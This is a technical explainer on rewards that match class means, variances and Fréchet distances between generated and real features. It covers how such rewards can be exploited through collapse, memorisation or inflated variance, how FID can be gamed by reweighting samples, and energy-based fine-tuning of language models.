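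The simplex works only if real outputs can reach its points. If sentences in a class average one comma with a standard deviation of one, the triangle above could have a point at −0.2 commas. Rotating the triangle can avoid the negative number but not the fractions, and with thousands of neural-network features it is hard to know which vectors any image could produce. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) pushed 4,096 copies of one image towards a similar set of points, and FID fell to 11.2% of its initial value rather than to zero.

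### Any finite list of statistics

Adding more statistics, such as skewness or the frequency of particular phrases, does not fully solve the problem, because for any finite list of averages there is a generator with only finitely many different outputs that matches them all.

The argument is simplest for means. The class mean is an average of the feature vectors of real examples, so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region containing them. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a convex hull in $d$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of the original points. Repeating at most $d+1$ real examples with the right frequencies therefore matches all $d$ means.

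The same reasoning applies to other statistics once they are written in terms of averages. Variance depends on the average of a feature and the average of its square, while covariance depends on the averages of two features and the average of their product. Treating each square or product as another feature turns variance and covariance matching into mean matching.

For any $m$ functions with finite averages, some set of at most $m+1$ weighted points reproduces all $m$ averages. *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) calls this general result the Richter–Tchakaloff theorem and proves it using Carathéodory's theorem. The bound is $m+1$ rather than $m$ because the weights must add up to one, a requirement that *Approximation of Optimal Transport problems with marginal moments constraints* (2019) handles by adding the constant 1 to the list of functions. Tchakaloff's 1957 version was a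 special case of a result Rosenbloom published in 1952, according to *The multidimensional truncated Moment Problem* (2018). Richter and Rogosinski proved the general case at about the same time as Tchakaloff's work.

The points can all come from the original population, so unreachable outputs are no longer a problem. A generator could get a perfect score by memorising a limited number of real examples and repeating them with the right frequencies. For averages of products of up to $q$ features, *An extension of the mean value theorem* (2025) gives an upper limit of $\binom{d+q}{d}$ examples.

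| Statistics in the reward | Most examples needed, 67 features | Most examples needed, 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 68 | 2,049 |
| Means and variances | 135 | 4,097 |
| Means and full covariance | 2,346 | 2,100,225 |
| All averages up to third order | 54,740 | 1,435,853,825 |

These are upper limits, and a generator may need far fewer outputs. The simplex matches the full covariance of 2,048 features with 2,049 points instead of 2.1 million, because its points don't have to be real examples. Still, the limits grow quickly, so a long list of statistics may make this kind of memorisation impractical.

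With one feature, though, a generator can match even four statistics and still collapse severely. Suppose two thirds of sentences have 20 words, one sixth have about 6 and one sixth have about 34. Apart from rounding, these lengths have the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) as a bell curve with mean 20 and standard deviation 8. This is the one-dimensional case of a set of points that Julier and Uhlmann describe.

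*The proof of Tchakaloff's Theorem* also implies that a generator can match a list of target averages if and only if the list lies in the convex hull of the feature vectors it can produce. For example, a generator that writes only 10-word and 110-word sentences can reach an average of 20 words, but one that never writes a sentence longer than 15 words can't.

These results show that collapsed generators with perfect scores exist, but not that training will find one. The reference population also has a perfect score, so the reward doesn't favor either.

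### How small batches favour collapse

So far the batch average has matched the generator's mean exactly. But a generator usually produces its outputs independently, so it can't make 1-word and 39-word sentences alternate. It can only choose each length with probability one half, so the average of a small batch will miss 20 by chance.

The size of these misses depends on the generator's spread. The average of $n$ independent outputs has mean $m_k$ and variance $s_k^2/n$. Its expected squared distance from $\mu_k$ is the squared error in the mean plus this variance, so the expected penalty is

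$$\sum_k\left(\frac{(m_k-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}+\frac{s_k^2}{n\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

A faithful generator has $m_k=\mu_k$ and $s_k=\sigma_k$, so its expected penalty is $d/n$. A generator that always produces the class mean has a penalty of zero. The batch-level reward thus favors uniform outputs, as the sample-level reward does, but by a margin $n$ times smaller. At $n=1$, the two rewards are identical.

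The preference can hide errors. With batches of 16, a generator that always writes 22-word sentences has the same expected penalty as real news, 1/16, even though its mean is wrong and its sentence lengths never vary. With batches of 64, a generator that always writes 21-word sentences also ties with real news. In general, a constant generator ties with a faithful one if it misses every class mean by $1/\sqrt n$ standard deviations.

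For one Gaussian feature and a base model that already matches the class, the best trade-off between the reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ keeps a fraction $n\beta/(n\beta+2)$ of the variance, where $n$ is the batch size. At $\beta=2$, that is 50% for single outputs, 94% for batches of 16 and 98.5% for batches of 64.

Related distances show similar sampling effects. Chen calculated FID between two sets of real-image features. It fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set to 1.99 with 25,000. That is a 12.2-fold drop for a 12.5-fold increase in sample size, close to the $1/n$ pattern in the formula. Nieth and colleagues found that a kernel distance between two samples of human-written news fell sharply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts.

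Chen also found cases where small samples made collapse look better. With 2,500 images in each set, moving one set's features 10% closer to their mean improved FID slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43. In a harder test with 128 features and 200 samples, severely collapsed sets scored better on FID than mildly collapsed ones in 73 of 100 comparisons. FID has a spread term that should penalise shrinkage, so sampling error must have outweighed it.

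A developer can remove this bias from the batch-level reward without using larger batches. For one feature, the squared error of the batch average is a sum over all pairs of outputs:

$$(\bar f-\mu)^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n(f_i-\mu)(f_j-\mu)$$

The terms that pair an output with itself are squared deviations, and they are the source of the preference for uniform outputs. Dropping them and averaging the rest gives an unbiased estimator of the penalty:

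$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{(f_i-\mu)(f_j-\mu)}{\sigma^2}$$

When two outputs are independent, the expected product of their deviations is $(m-\mu)^2$, regardless of the spread. Suppose a generator writes sentences of 12 or 28 words at random, and we score them in batches of two. The estimate is 1 if the lengths are equal and −1 if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0, which is correct for a generator with the right mean.

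With this correction, faithful, constant and wildly varied generators again score the same if their means are right. The batch score no longer favours collapse, but it doesn't favour matching the reference population over other ways of getting the mean right.

The correction also depends on the outputs being independent. A generator that writes the whole batch in one response can coordinate the lengths. For example, a pair of sentences with 1 and 39 words has an estimated penalty of −5.6 every time, which is better than the zero that was meant to be a perfect score. More extreme pairs would score better still.

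## Estimating class statistics and dividing by within-class variance

The calculations so far assumed that the class mean and variance were known. In practice, a developer estimates both from a limited number of real examples. Dividing by the variance changes the units and also determines how much each feature counts.

### How the variance sets a feature's weight

Dividing by the within-class variance puts the features on a common scale. It also makes the penalty for a given deviation smaller where real examples vary more. If news sentence lengths have a standard deviation of 8 words, a sentence 8 words longer than the mean gets a penalty of 1. The same deviation would get a penalty of 16 in a class of headlines with a standard deviation of 2 words.

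The penalty weights each squared deviation by $1/\sigma^2$, which statisticians call inverse-variance weighting. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore has 10,000 times the weight of a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

Dividing by the variance gives enormous weight to features that hardly vary. Suppose a feature is 1 if a sentence ends with a full stop and 0 otherwise, and 99.99% of real news sentences end with one. The standard deviation is then 0.01, and a sentence without a full stop gets a penalty of 9,999, the same penalty a sentence of about 820 words would get for its length.

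The batch-level reward has the same imbalance. A generator that leaves out 1% of its full stops gets a penalty of 0.98 on this feature, about the same as it would get for averaging 28 words per sentence instead of 20.

A heavy weight on a low-variance feature is sometimes right. If nearly every real sentence has a verb, a sentence without one is probably defective. But the formula gives a missing trailing space the same weight if trailing spaces are equally common in the reference files, because variance measures how consistent a feature is, not how much readers care about it.

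The imbalance matters during training, when the quickest way to raise the reward is often to correct the features that vary least. It disappears if the generator's output is a perfect copy of the class, because each feature then adds 1 to the average sample-level penalty, whatever its variance.

### Floors, caps and shrinkage

Developers can limit these weights in several ways, and each one lets some errors through. The table shows three of them applied to the missing full stop.

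| Change to the formula | Penalty for a missing full stop | Errors that become cheap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | None |
| Add 0.001 to every variance | 909 | Small errors in features that hardly vary |
| Move the variance 10% of the way to 0.25, its value across all classes | 40 | Errors in features that are constant only in this class |
| Cap each feature's penalty at 9 | 9 | Any error beyond three standard deviations |

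Adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance keeps every weight from exceeding $1/\varepsilon$. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use $\varepsilon = 0.001$ when they whiten image features in *AdvFD*. They calculate that this lowers the whitened variance in each direction below 1 by $\varepsilon/(\lambda+\varepsilon)$, where $\lambda$ is the original variance. The error is below 1% when $\lambda$ is at least 0.1, but it would be 91% for the full-stop feature, where $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The generator could then leave out 3.3% of its full stops and receive the same batch-level penalty as for leaving out 1% without $\varepsilon$.

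A single floor also affects features differently depending on their units. For sentence length, with a variance of 64 squared words, adding 0.001 changes almost nothing. LexReward, the legal-writing reward described earlier, divides deviations in the share of conjunctions by about 0.0116. If 0.0116 were a standard deviation, adding the same floor to the variance would cut the feature's weight by a factor of about eight. A developer can avoid this by setting each feature's floor as a fraction of its variance across all classes.

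Shrinkage blends the estimated variance with another value. If that value is the feature's variance across all classes, shrinkage mostly lowers the weight of features that are constant in one class but vary elsewhere, which may be the features that distinguish that class. It barely changes the weight of a feature that is nearly constant everywhere, such as a trailing space. Blending with one fixed number for all features would lower the weights of both kinds of feature.

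A cap makes the penalty constant beyond a certain deviation. With a cap of 9, a 44-word sentence and a 1,000-word sentence get the same penalty for length, so a generator whose sentences are all past the cap has no incentive to shorten them slightly. It can also ignore a feature entirely and receive only a fixed penalty. The style factor in *Aligning Autoresearch* has the same property because it stops falling at four standard deviations.

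### The cost of ignoring correlations

Floors and caps adjust features one at a time, so they can't correct for the correlations that the diagonal formula ignores. For example, if the correlation between sentence length and comma count is now 0.9, the diagonal formula gives a penalty of $2^2 + (-2)^2 = 8$ to a sentence whose length is two standard deviations above average and whose comma count is two below.

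With the full covariance matrix, the penalty for two z-scores with correlation $\rho$ is

$$\frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{2(1+\rho)}+\frac{(z_1-z_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}$$

The left-hand term measures how far the two features depart from average together, and the right-hand term how far they depart from each other. For this sentence, the z-scores sum to 0 and differ by 4, so the penalty is $16/0.2 = 80$. A sentence two standard deviations above average on both features has a penalty of only 4.2, although the diagonal formula gives both sentences a penalty of 8.

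By giving a score of 8 instead of 80, the diagonal reward treats a practically impossible result as merely unusual. If the features were Gaussian and uncorrelated, about 1 real sentence in 55 would score 8 or more. If they were Gaussian with the true correlation, about four sentences in a billion billion would score 80 or more.

The diagonal formula also counts the same error once for each feature that measures it, so length gets more weight if the developer measures it in more ways. A developer might include ten measures of length, such as words, characters and syllables, with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair. A sentence two standard deviations too long on all ten then has a penalty of 40 under the diagonal formula, compared with 4.4 under the full formula.

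Using the full covariance, though, extends the problem of near-constant features to combinations of features. The difference between the two z-scores above varies little in real sentences, so it gets a large weight. At a correlation of 0.99, the penalty of 80 would become 800, and a small error in the estimated correlation would change the penalty greatly.

Shrinkage also helps here. *New Methods for Handling Singular Sample Covariance Matrices* (2011) describes the conventional method, which blends the estimated matrix with the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). This keeps the directions along which the features vary independently and raises the smallest variances along them. For standardised features, it moves the penalty from the full formula towards the diagonal one.

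| Weight on the identity matrix | Penalty at (+2, −2) | Penalty at (+2, +2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full covariance) | 80 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 (diagonal) | 8 | 8 |

### Too few reference examples

Small samples make the weights too large on average, even when the variance estimate is unbiased, because underestimating the variance raises a weight more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. An estimate 50% too low doubles the weight, while one 50% too high reduces it by only a third.

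For a Gaussian feature with $N$ reference examples, the estimated variance $\hat\sigma^2$ satisfies

$$E\left[\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\right]=\frac{N-1}{N-3}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

With five examples, the factor is 4/2, so the expected weight is twice the correct one. With three or fewer, the expectation is infinite.

The errors also differ between features. With five examples, about 9% of Gaussian features get more than four times their correct weight, and 1.8% get more than ten times. Among 2,048 features, about 36 would get more than ten times their correct weight by chance alone.

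Binary features can be worse. Suppose 10% of the sentences in a class contain a quotation. In a sample of five, there is a 59% chance that no sentence contains one. The estimated variance is then zero, and the penalty for any quotation is infinite. Adding 0.001 to the variance reduces the penalty to 1,000, but with the true mean and variance it would be 9.

The estimated mean is also inaccurate. With five examples, a faithful generator has an expected batch-level penalty of 0.4 per Gaussian feature, however large its batch. A generator that matches the averages of those five examples has a penalty of zero, so the reward favours copying the reference sample's chance deviations. With 50 examples, the faithful generator's expected penalty falls to 0.02 per feature.

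Cosmologists have studied the same estimation problem because they use inverse covariance matrices to fit models to galaxy surveys. *Large Covariance Matrices* (2018) gives the general result for $d$ Gaussian features: the inverse of the estimated matrix is too large, on average, by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-D},\qquad D=\frac{d+1}{N-1}$$

| Reference examples | Factor for 1 feature | Factor for 100 features |
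|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | No inverse |
| 50 | 1.04 | No inverse |
| 110 | 1.02 | 13.6 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.11 |

Multiplying the inverse by $1-D$ removes the bias. This has little effect on a reward for one class, because it scales every weight equally and leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. It matters more when classes have different numbers of examples. Without it, the weights for a class with five examples would on average be twice as large as they should be, while those for a class with thousands would be nearly right. Multiplying by $1-D$ can't correct errors in the weights of individual features. *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026) notes that random errors remain in the inverse after the bias is gone.

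When there are no more examples than features, the estimated covariance matrix can't have full rank, so it has no inverse. With 50 images and 2,048 features, for example, the sample has no variance in at least 1,999 directions.

A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the variances that are above zero and gives the other directions a weight of zero. A reward that used it would be easy to exploit, because the generator could change its outputs along those 1,999 directions without affecting the reward. *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* advises against the pseudoinverse even for fitting models, because its bias depends on the true covariance, which nobody knows in advance.

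The best argument for the diagonal formula is that it requires estimating only 2,048 variances, while the full covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries. With few examples, a stable reward that ignores correlations may be better than one based on correlations that are mostly noise.

The Fréchet distance needs no inverse, but small samples affect it too. In *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020) had 50 validation images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Their per-class distances were very unstable, so they calculated the distance from 50 randomly chosen features out of 2,048 and averaged over 100 repeats. This makes the estimate steadier, but fewer than 6% of feature pairs would fall in the same subset, so most correlations between features go unchecked.

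### Whose variance to divide by

The formula divides by the variance of real examples, which the generator can't change. Dividing by the generator's own variance would create a loophole. The batch-level penalty for one feature would become

$$\frac{(m-\mu)^2}{s^2}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the generator's mean and standard deviation. The generator could lower this by moving $m$ towards $\mu$ or by making $s$ larger.

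Suppose a generator's news sentences average 28 words instead of 20. With a standard deviation $s$ of 8, the penalty is 1. If 90% of the sentences have one word and 10% have 271, the average is still 28, but $s$ rises to 81 and the penalty falls to 0.01. Whenever the mean is wrong by more than $s$, a small increase in $s$ lowers the penalty more than an equal correction to the mean.

The mistake is easy to make because statistical tests often divide by the sample's own variance. A t-test measures how strong the evidence is that a sample's mean differs from a target, and a highly variable sample gives weaker evidence. Rewarding a generator for showing no significant difference would therefore encourage erratic output.

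Dividing by the generator's variance removes the direct incentive to collapse, because the average sample-level penalty becomes $(m-\mu)^2/s^2 + 1$, which does not increase with the generator's spread. But unless the mean is exactly right, the penalty keeps falling as the spread grows, so the generator has an incentive to spread out without limit.

Two recent training methods whiten with different matrices. The first, by Gao and colleagues, uses the covariance of real features. It trains a feature network to increase the Fréchet distance and a generator to decrease it. Without whitening, the network could multiply all its features by a constant $c$ and increase the distance by a factor of $c^2$ without finding any new difference between the images. Dividing by the scale of the real features cancels this factor. In their test, FID was 0.79 with whitening and 10.69 without. This shows that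 the scale of learned features needs controlling, but a reward with fixed features has no network being trained to inflate that scale.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) instead whitens by the generator's features when training language models to match average features of real text. It uses the second-moment matrix, the average product of each pair of features without subtracting the means, because the whitened squared distance between the means is then a lower bound on the chi-squared divergence between real and generated text. When the two distributions are close, that divergence is about twice the KL divergence that ordinary language-model training reduces.

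Jelassi and colleagues treat the matrix as a constant when they calculate each update, because their gradient method can't handle its dependence on the generator. This also removes the direct incentive to inflate the variance, since the updates don't include the effect of changing the divisor.

Their estimate of the matrix is very rough because they generate only four completions per prompt and use thousands of features. The matrix therefore never has an inverse, so they use the pseudoinverse. They prove that, if the distinct feature vectors are linearly independent, whitening makes any two different ones orthogonal. The part of the reward that discourages similar completions then penalises only completions with identical features. If a comma changes an answer's features at all, the reward treats the two versions as being as different as two unrelated answers. Even so, removing the whitening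 was one of the most harmful changes they tested, so a poor estimate may still be useful.

For a class-mean reward, the real variance is still the safer divisor, and a developer can estimate it once from all the reference examples.

### Pooled and per-class statistics

A developer with few examples per class might pool them and calculate one mean and variance for all classes. This makes the estimates more stable, but the reward no longer depends on whether each output belongs to the requested class. The Fréchet loss of Yang and colleagues likewise compares the mean and covariance of all real images with those of all generated images, without using class labels.

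Suppose half the reference sentences come from news and average 20 words, and half come from court judgments and average 40. Sentence length has a standard deviation of 8 in both classes. The pooled mean is 30. The pooled variance is the average variance within the classes, 64, plus the variance of the class means, 100, so the pooled standard deviation is 12.8. All four generators below match the pooled mean and standard deviation exactly.

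| Generator | News: mean, standard deviation | Judgments: mean, standard deviation | Per-class penalty on means | Per-class penalty with spread term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 20, 8 | 40, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the classes | 40, 8 | 20, 8 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Ignores the class | 30, 12.8 | 30, 12.8 | 1.56 | 1.92 |
| Collapses on news | 20, 0 | 40, 11.3 | 0 | 0.59 |

The penalties in the last two columns are averages over the two classes. Per-class means are enough to detect the generators that swap or ignore the classes, but detecting the collapse also requires the variances.

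Pooling also makes the divisor too large. A 40-word news sentence is 2.5 standard deviations above the news average, so its penalty is 6.25, but pooled statistics reduce the penalty to 0.61.

A generator that chooses how often to produce each class can also hide errors by changing the proportions. Suppose its sentences are five words too long in both classes, averaging 25 and 45 words. If it writes news 75% of the time, the pooled mean is still 30. The pooled standard deviation is then 11.8 instead of 12.8, which adds less than 0.01 to a standardised Fréchet distance.

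Benny and colleagues split the comparison into two distances to catch such errors. The within-class distance is the Fréchet distance between real and generated examples of the same class, averaged over classes. The between-class distance compares the set of real class means with the set of generated ones. They prove that the pooled Fréchet distance is never larger than the sum of these two distances, so the pooled distance can be small even when the other two are large.

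The between-class distance isn't enough by itself. If a generator swaps news and judgments, its class means are still 20 and 40 words, so the between-class distance is zero even though the within-class distance is 400 squared words.

One comparison of several older image generators used CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and features from a classifier called VGG-16. Two of the generators, SGAN and ACGAN, had almost the same pooled distance but differed greatly in how well they controlled the class of their images.

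| Measure on CIFAR10 | SGAN | ACGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Fréchet distance | 4.46 | 4.23 |
| Within-class distance | 17.07 | 6.84 |
| Between-class distance | 12.34 | 5.25 |
| Images classified as the requested class | 11.27% | 75.43% |
| People's rating for matching the class, out of 10 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

With ten classes, SGAN's accuracy of 11.27% is close to guessing. This failure shows how little a pooled score reveals about control, though it isn't a fair judgement of the original SGAN, which Benny and colleagues had adapted to accept class labels. In a separate simulation with handwritten digits, they randomly reassigned the labels of real images. The pooled distance stayed constant, while both class-based distances rose.

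As a compromise for small classes, a developer can use a separate mean for each class but average the within-class variances over all of them. With 1,000 classes of five examples each, the average inverse variance for a Gaussian feature is then only about 0.05% too high, instead of 100% when each class uses its own variance. The class means are still noisy, and the method assumes that every class varies by the same amount, so the penalties are too harsh for naturally varied classes and too mild for uniform ones.

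### Class proportions in FID

Class proportions can strongly affect a Fréchet distance even without explicit labels. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this for FID. The Inception network learned to classify photographs into the ImageNet classes, and a single linear layer converts its features into scores for those classes.

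This causes odd behaviour on FFHQ, a collection of human portraits. ImageNet has no class for faces, so Inception often classifies a portrait by an accessory, such as a bow tie or a seat belt. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of the images affected FID most and found that areas outside the face mattered more than the face.

They then tried to improve FID without changing the generator. They drew images from a trained StyleGAN2 and kept only enough in each predicted class to match the class proportions in the real data. This required between 800,000 and 1.5 million images per dataset. On five datasets, FID fell by 10% to 13%. As a check, they calculated the same distance with features from CLIP, which was trained on images and captions instead of ImageNet classes, and it fell by less than 2%.

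A more direct attack, which adjusted the sampling weights of 250,000 generated images to minimise FID, worked much better. On FFHQ, drawing 50,000 images with those weights lowered FID from 5.63 to 1.82, but lowered the CLIP-based distance only from 2.90 to 2.78. Images with clear defects appeared about equally often among those with the highest and lowest weights.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues concluded that almost all of the improvement was invisible to people. That seems right, although matching the real proportion of bow ties does make the generated set slightly more like the real one, which someone building a synthetic portrait archive might want. But a gain that small doesn't justify a two-thirds reduction in a score that people read as image quality.

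The attack selected among existing images, so it didn't show that training would find the same shortcut. A comparison of two generators is more relevant to training. Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator used features from a network trained on ImageNet, had a better FID on FFHQ than StyleGAN2 (4.71 versus 5.63). But its faces were more distorted, and its CLIP-based distance was worse (4.87 versus 2.90). Its training probably favoured ImageNet-like details that FID also measures.

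Per-class statistics don't fully solve this, because classes usually contain smaller groups. News, for example, includes captions and body text, and a generator can match the average for news by changing their proportions, just as it can match a pooled average by changing the proportions of news and judgments.

### A target spread for each identity

*Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition* (Jia, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a face-generation system that treats each person as a class and rewards a specific amount of variation within each class. The system produces synthetic images for training recognition systems when privacy rules limit the supply of real ones. Each person's images have to look like that person but should also vary in pose, lighting and expression.

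The reward has three terms, with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25:

- **Identity** is the similarity between a generated image's features and the average features of real images of that person.
- **Coverage** rewards similarity to the individual real images and penalises similarity among the generated ones.
- **Spread** is the negative squared gap between the total variance of the generated features and a target based on the real total variance.

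The identity term resembles the sample-level class-mean reward and, like it, favours collapse. The features are unit vectors, so their total variance is one minus the squared length of their mean, apart from a small-sample correction. Their average similarity to any fixed direction can't exceed the length of that mean. A total variance of 0.36 therefore limits the average similarity to 0.8, and a similarity of 1 requires zero variance. The spread term counteracts this by penalizing zero variance.

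Its target is also less sensitive to small samples than an inverse variance, because the term compares variances instead of dividing by them. Having few real images of a person makes the target noisy but doesn't inflate it on average.

However, the total variance doesn't show how variation is divided among features. If two features, such as lighting and pose, each have a variance of 0.1 in real images, a generator with a variance of 0.2 in lighting and 0 in pose has the same total. The coverage term may discourage this, since it compares the generated images with individual real ones.

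Jia and colleagues divide each term by its standard deviation within the batch so that no term dominates because of its units. They then pass the weighted sum of the terms through a function that levels off at −1 and 1, so raising the sum from 2 to 3 increases the reward by only about 0.03.

They tested the system by training face-recognition models on the synthetic images and averaging accuracy over five benchmarks. Accuracy was 78.18% with the identity term, rose to 78.65% when they added coverage, and reached 79.07% when they then added spread. Training on the real images gave 78.47%. The spread term's gain of 0.42 percentage points is small, and its effect without the coverage term is unknown because they added the terms in a fixed order. Recognition accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether each person's images reached the target spread.

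## Turning a batch score into rewards for single outputs

The batch-level reward gives one score to many outputs, but reinforcement learning makes individual outputs more or less likely. A developer who trains on a batch score therefore has to decide how much of it to assign to each output. For the squared distance between means, the developer can calculate this exactly with calculus.

### The reward for one output

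Take one feature, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces output $x$. The generator's mean is $m=\sum_x \pi(x)f(x)$, and its penalty in a large batch is $(m-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty is $2(m-\mu)/\sigma^2$ times the gradient of $m$, which is

$$\nabla m=\sum_x f(x)\,\nabla\pi(x)=E\left[f(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\right]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(x)$ is the direction in which changing the generator's parameters increases the probability of $x$ fastest. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO take a step in this direction for each sampled output, multiplied by the output's reward. These steps lower the penalty if the reward for $x$ is $2f(x)(\mu-m)/\sigma^2$.

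The true mean $m$ is unknown, so training has to estimate it from the batch. The average of the other outputs, $\bar f_{k,-j}$ for feature $k$, doesn't depend on output $j$, so using it keeps the expected update exact. Summed over features, the reward for output $j$ is

$$r_j=\sum_k\frac{2f_k(x_j)\left(\mu_k-\bar f_{k,-j}\right)}{\sigma_k^2}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{2f_k(x_j)\,\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}}_{\text{pull towards the reference}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{2f_k(x_j)\,\bar f_{k,-j}}{\sigma_k^2}}_{\text{push apart}}$$

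The pull term rewards similarity between the output's features and the class mean, and the push term penalizes similarity to the rest of the batch. If the batch average included output $j$ itself, the reward would also contain a penalty of $2/n$ times the output's squared feature value, divided by $\sigma_k^2$, which would again discourage spread.

### Why extreme outputs earn the most

In the news example, suppose the other sentences in the batch average 10 words instead of 20.

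| Sentence length | Pull term | Push term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 6.25 | −3.125 | 3.125 |
| 20 words | 12.5 | −6.25 | 6.25 |
| 100 words | 62.5 | −31.25 | 31.25 |

Each extra word adds 0.3125 to the reward, however long the sentence already is, so the 100-word sentence gets five times the reward of the perfectly typical one. The sample-level reward would be −100 for the 100-word sentence and 0 for the typical one.

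A generator whose sentences are too short on average can lower the penalty most quickly by writing a few very long ones. If it replaces 1% of its 10-word sentences with 100-word ones, its average rises by 0.9 words, compared with only 0.1 if the replacements are 20 words long.

Once the average reaches 20 words, the reward is zero at every length, so training stops favoring long sentences. But nothing removes the long sentences that training has already encouraged. If the average overshoots to 25, shorter sentences get higher rewards: −0.16 for one word, −3.1 for 20 words and −15.6 for 100 words.

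Small batches add noise to the rewards, especially for extreme outputs. In a batch of four from an already faithful generator, the average length of the other three sentences is typically about 4.6 words away from 20. By chance alone, that puts the reward of a 100-word sentence about 11.5 above or below that of a 20-word one.

How much harm this does depends on what the base model already writes. As with the sample-level reward, the best generator under a KL penalty multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential factor. Jelassi and colleagues show that the exponent here is a weighted sum of the output's features. As the penalty weakens, the average approaches its target, provided the generator can reach it. Suppose a base model writes 10-word sentences 90% of the time, 20-word sentences 9% and 100-word sentences 1%. Adjusting the weight on length until the average is 20 words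 gives shares of about 80%, 10% and 10%. The 100-word sentences become ten times as common, while the share of 20-word sentences rises only from 9% to about 10%.

If the base model's lengths instead follow a bell curve with mean 28 and standard deviation 8, the same procedure shifts the whole curve to a mean of 20 without changing its spread. This is close to what a developer would want, and much better than the narrowing caused by the sample-level reward. The danger comes from rare outputs with extreme feature values.

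### Energy-based fine-tuning

Jelassi and colleagues applied a reward of this kind to language models in March 2026. They call the method energy-based fine-tuning, because the exponent in the formula above plays the role of an energy. For coding, one training step works like this:

1. Cut a real text at many points. At each one, the text so far is the prompt, and the next eight tokens (words or pieces of words) are the real completion.
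2. Have the generator write four completions of the same length.
3. Feed the prompt with each completion into the feature network, a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. The features are its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth, with each of the three vectors scaled to length one.
4. Reward each completion with twice its similarity to the real completion, minus twice its average similarity to the other three.

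Before whitening, this is the reward $r_j$ without the division by variance and with one real completion in place of the class mean. A single completion is a very noisy estimate of the average over all the completions that could have followed the prompt. But the reward is linear in the real completion's features, so the noise averages out over training and the expected update stays correct.

Two design choices limit the reward for extreme completions. Every completion's feature vector has the same length before whitening, so none can count ten times as much as another. Each prompt also has its own target, so a strange completion of one prompt can't offset an error on another.

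Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, the average reward of the other completions, which reduces noise without changing the expected update. But here the other completions' push terms depend on completion $j$, so Jelassi and colleagues recalculate those terms without $j$.

They compute the whitening from only the four completions, which weakens the pull term. The real completion's features lie mostly outside the small space that the four completions span, and whitening discards that part. Training then mainly makes the completions differ from one another. To compensate, they rescale the pull term to lie between −2 and 2. After whitening, the push term penalises only duplicates. It is about 1.3 for a completion with one duplicate and 2 if all four are identical. With these changes, the updates no longer follow the gradient of any particular loss, so the results below support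 the modified reward more than the exact derivation.

An optional setting multiplies the push term by a factor $\alpha$ below 1 to make completions closer to the reference but less varied. This is equivalent to moving the target from $\mu$ to $\mu/\alpha$. In the news example, $\alpha=0.5$ would move the target to an average of 40 words, and $\alpha=0$ would reward longer sentences without limit. With feature vectors of fixed length, the generator can't overshoot like that, and instead concentrates on the completions most similar to the reference.

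In tests of this setting, the next-token loss (how badly the model predicts real text) rose during training at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=0.5$, but fell at $\alpha=1$. Mixing in ordinary next-token training with a weight of 0.1 prevented the rise. So the push term both rewards variety and keeps the target in the right place.

### Results against other training methods

Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token of real completions. RLVR trains a model on its own answers and rewards it based on an automatic check of each whole answer, which for coding was whether the program passed its tests. The table gives the best results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, after training on 100,000 programming questions with solutions.

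| Method | Problems solved, one attempt | Problems solved, 16 attempts | Next-token loss | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Energy-based fine-tuning solved slightly more problems than RLVR without running any tests. It also predicted real solutions better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly for that. Its next-token loss fell to about 0.25 even without any next-token training. Its lead over RLVR with 16 attempts suggests that it didn't gain accuracy by reducing variety, since a model that repeats itself gains little from extra attempts.

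The comparison on next-token loss, where RLVR did poorly, is less fair because its runs had no KL penalty to limit how far the model moved from its starting point. Starting RLVR from a model that had already had one round of supervised fine-tuning cut the loss to 0.389, which was still worse than no training.

The method is designed to lower the feature-matching loss, so an improvement there is unsurprising. The loss also has a minimum above zero, because it includes the natural variation among real completions, so the fall from 0.361 to 0.258 doesn't show what fraction of the error was removed. It is more informative that the improvement held for completions much longer than the eight tokens used in training.

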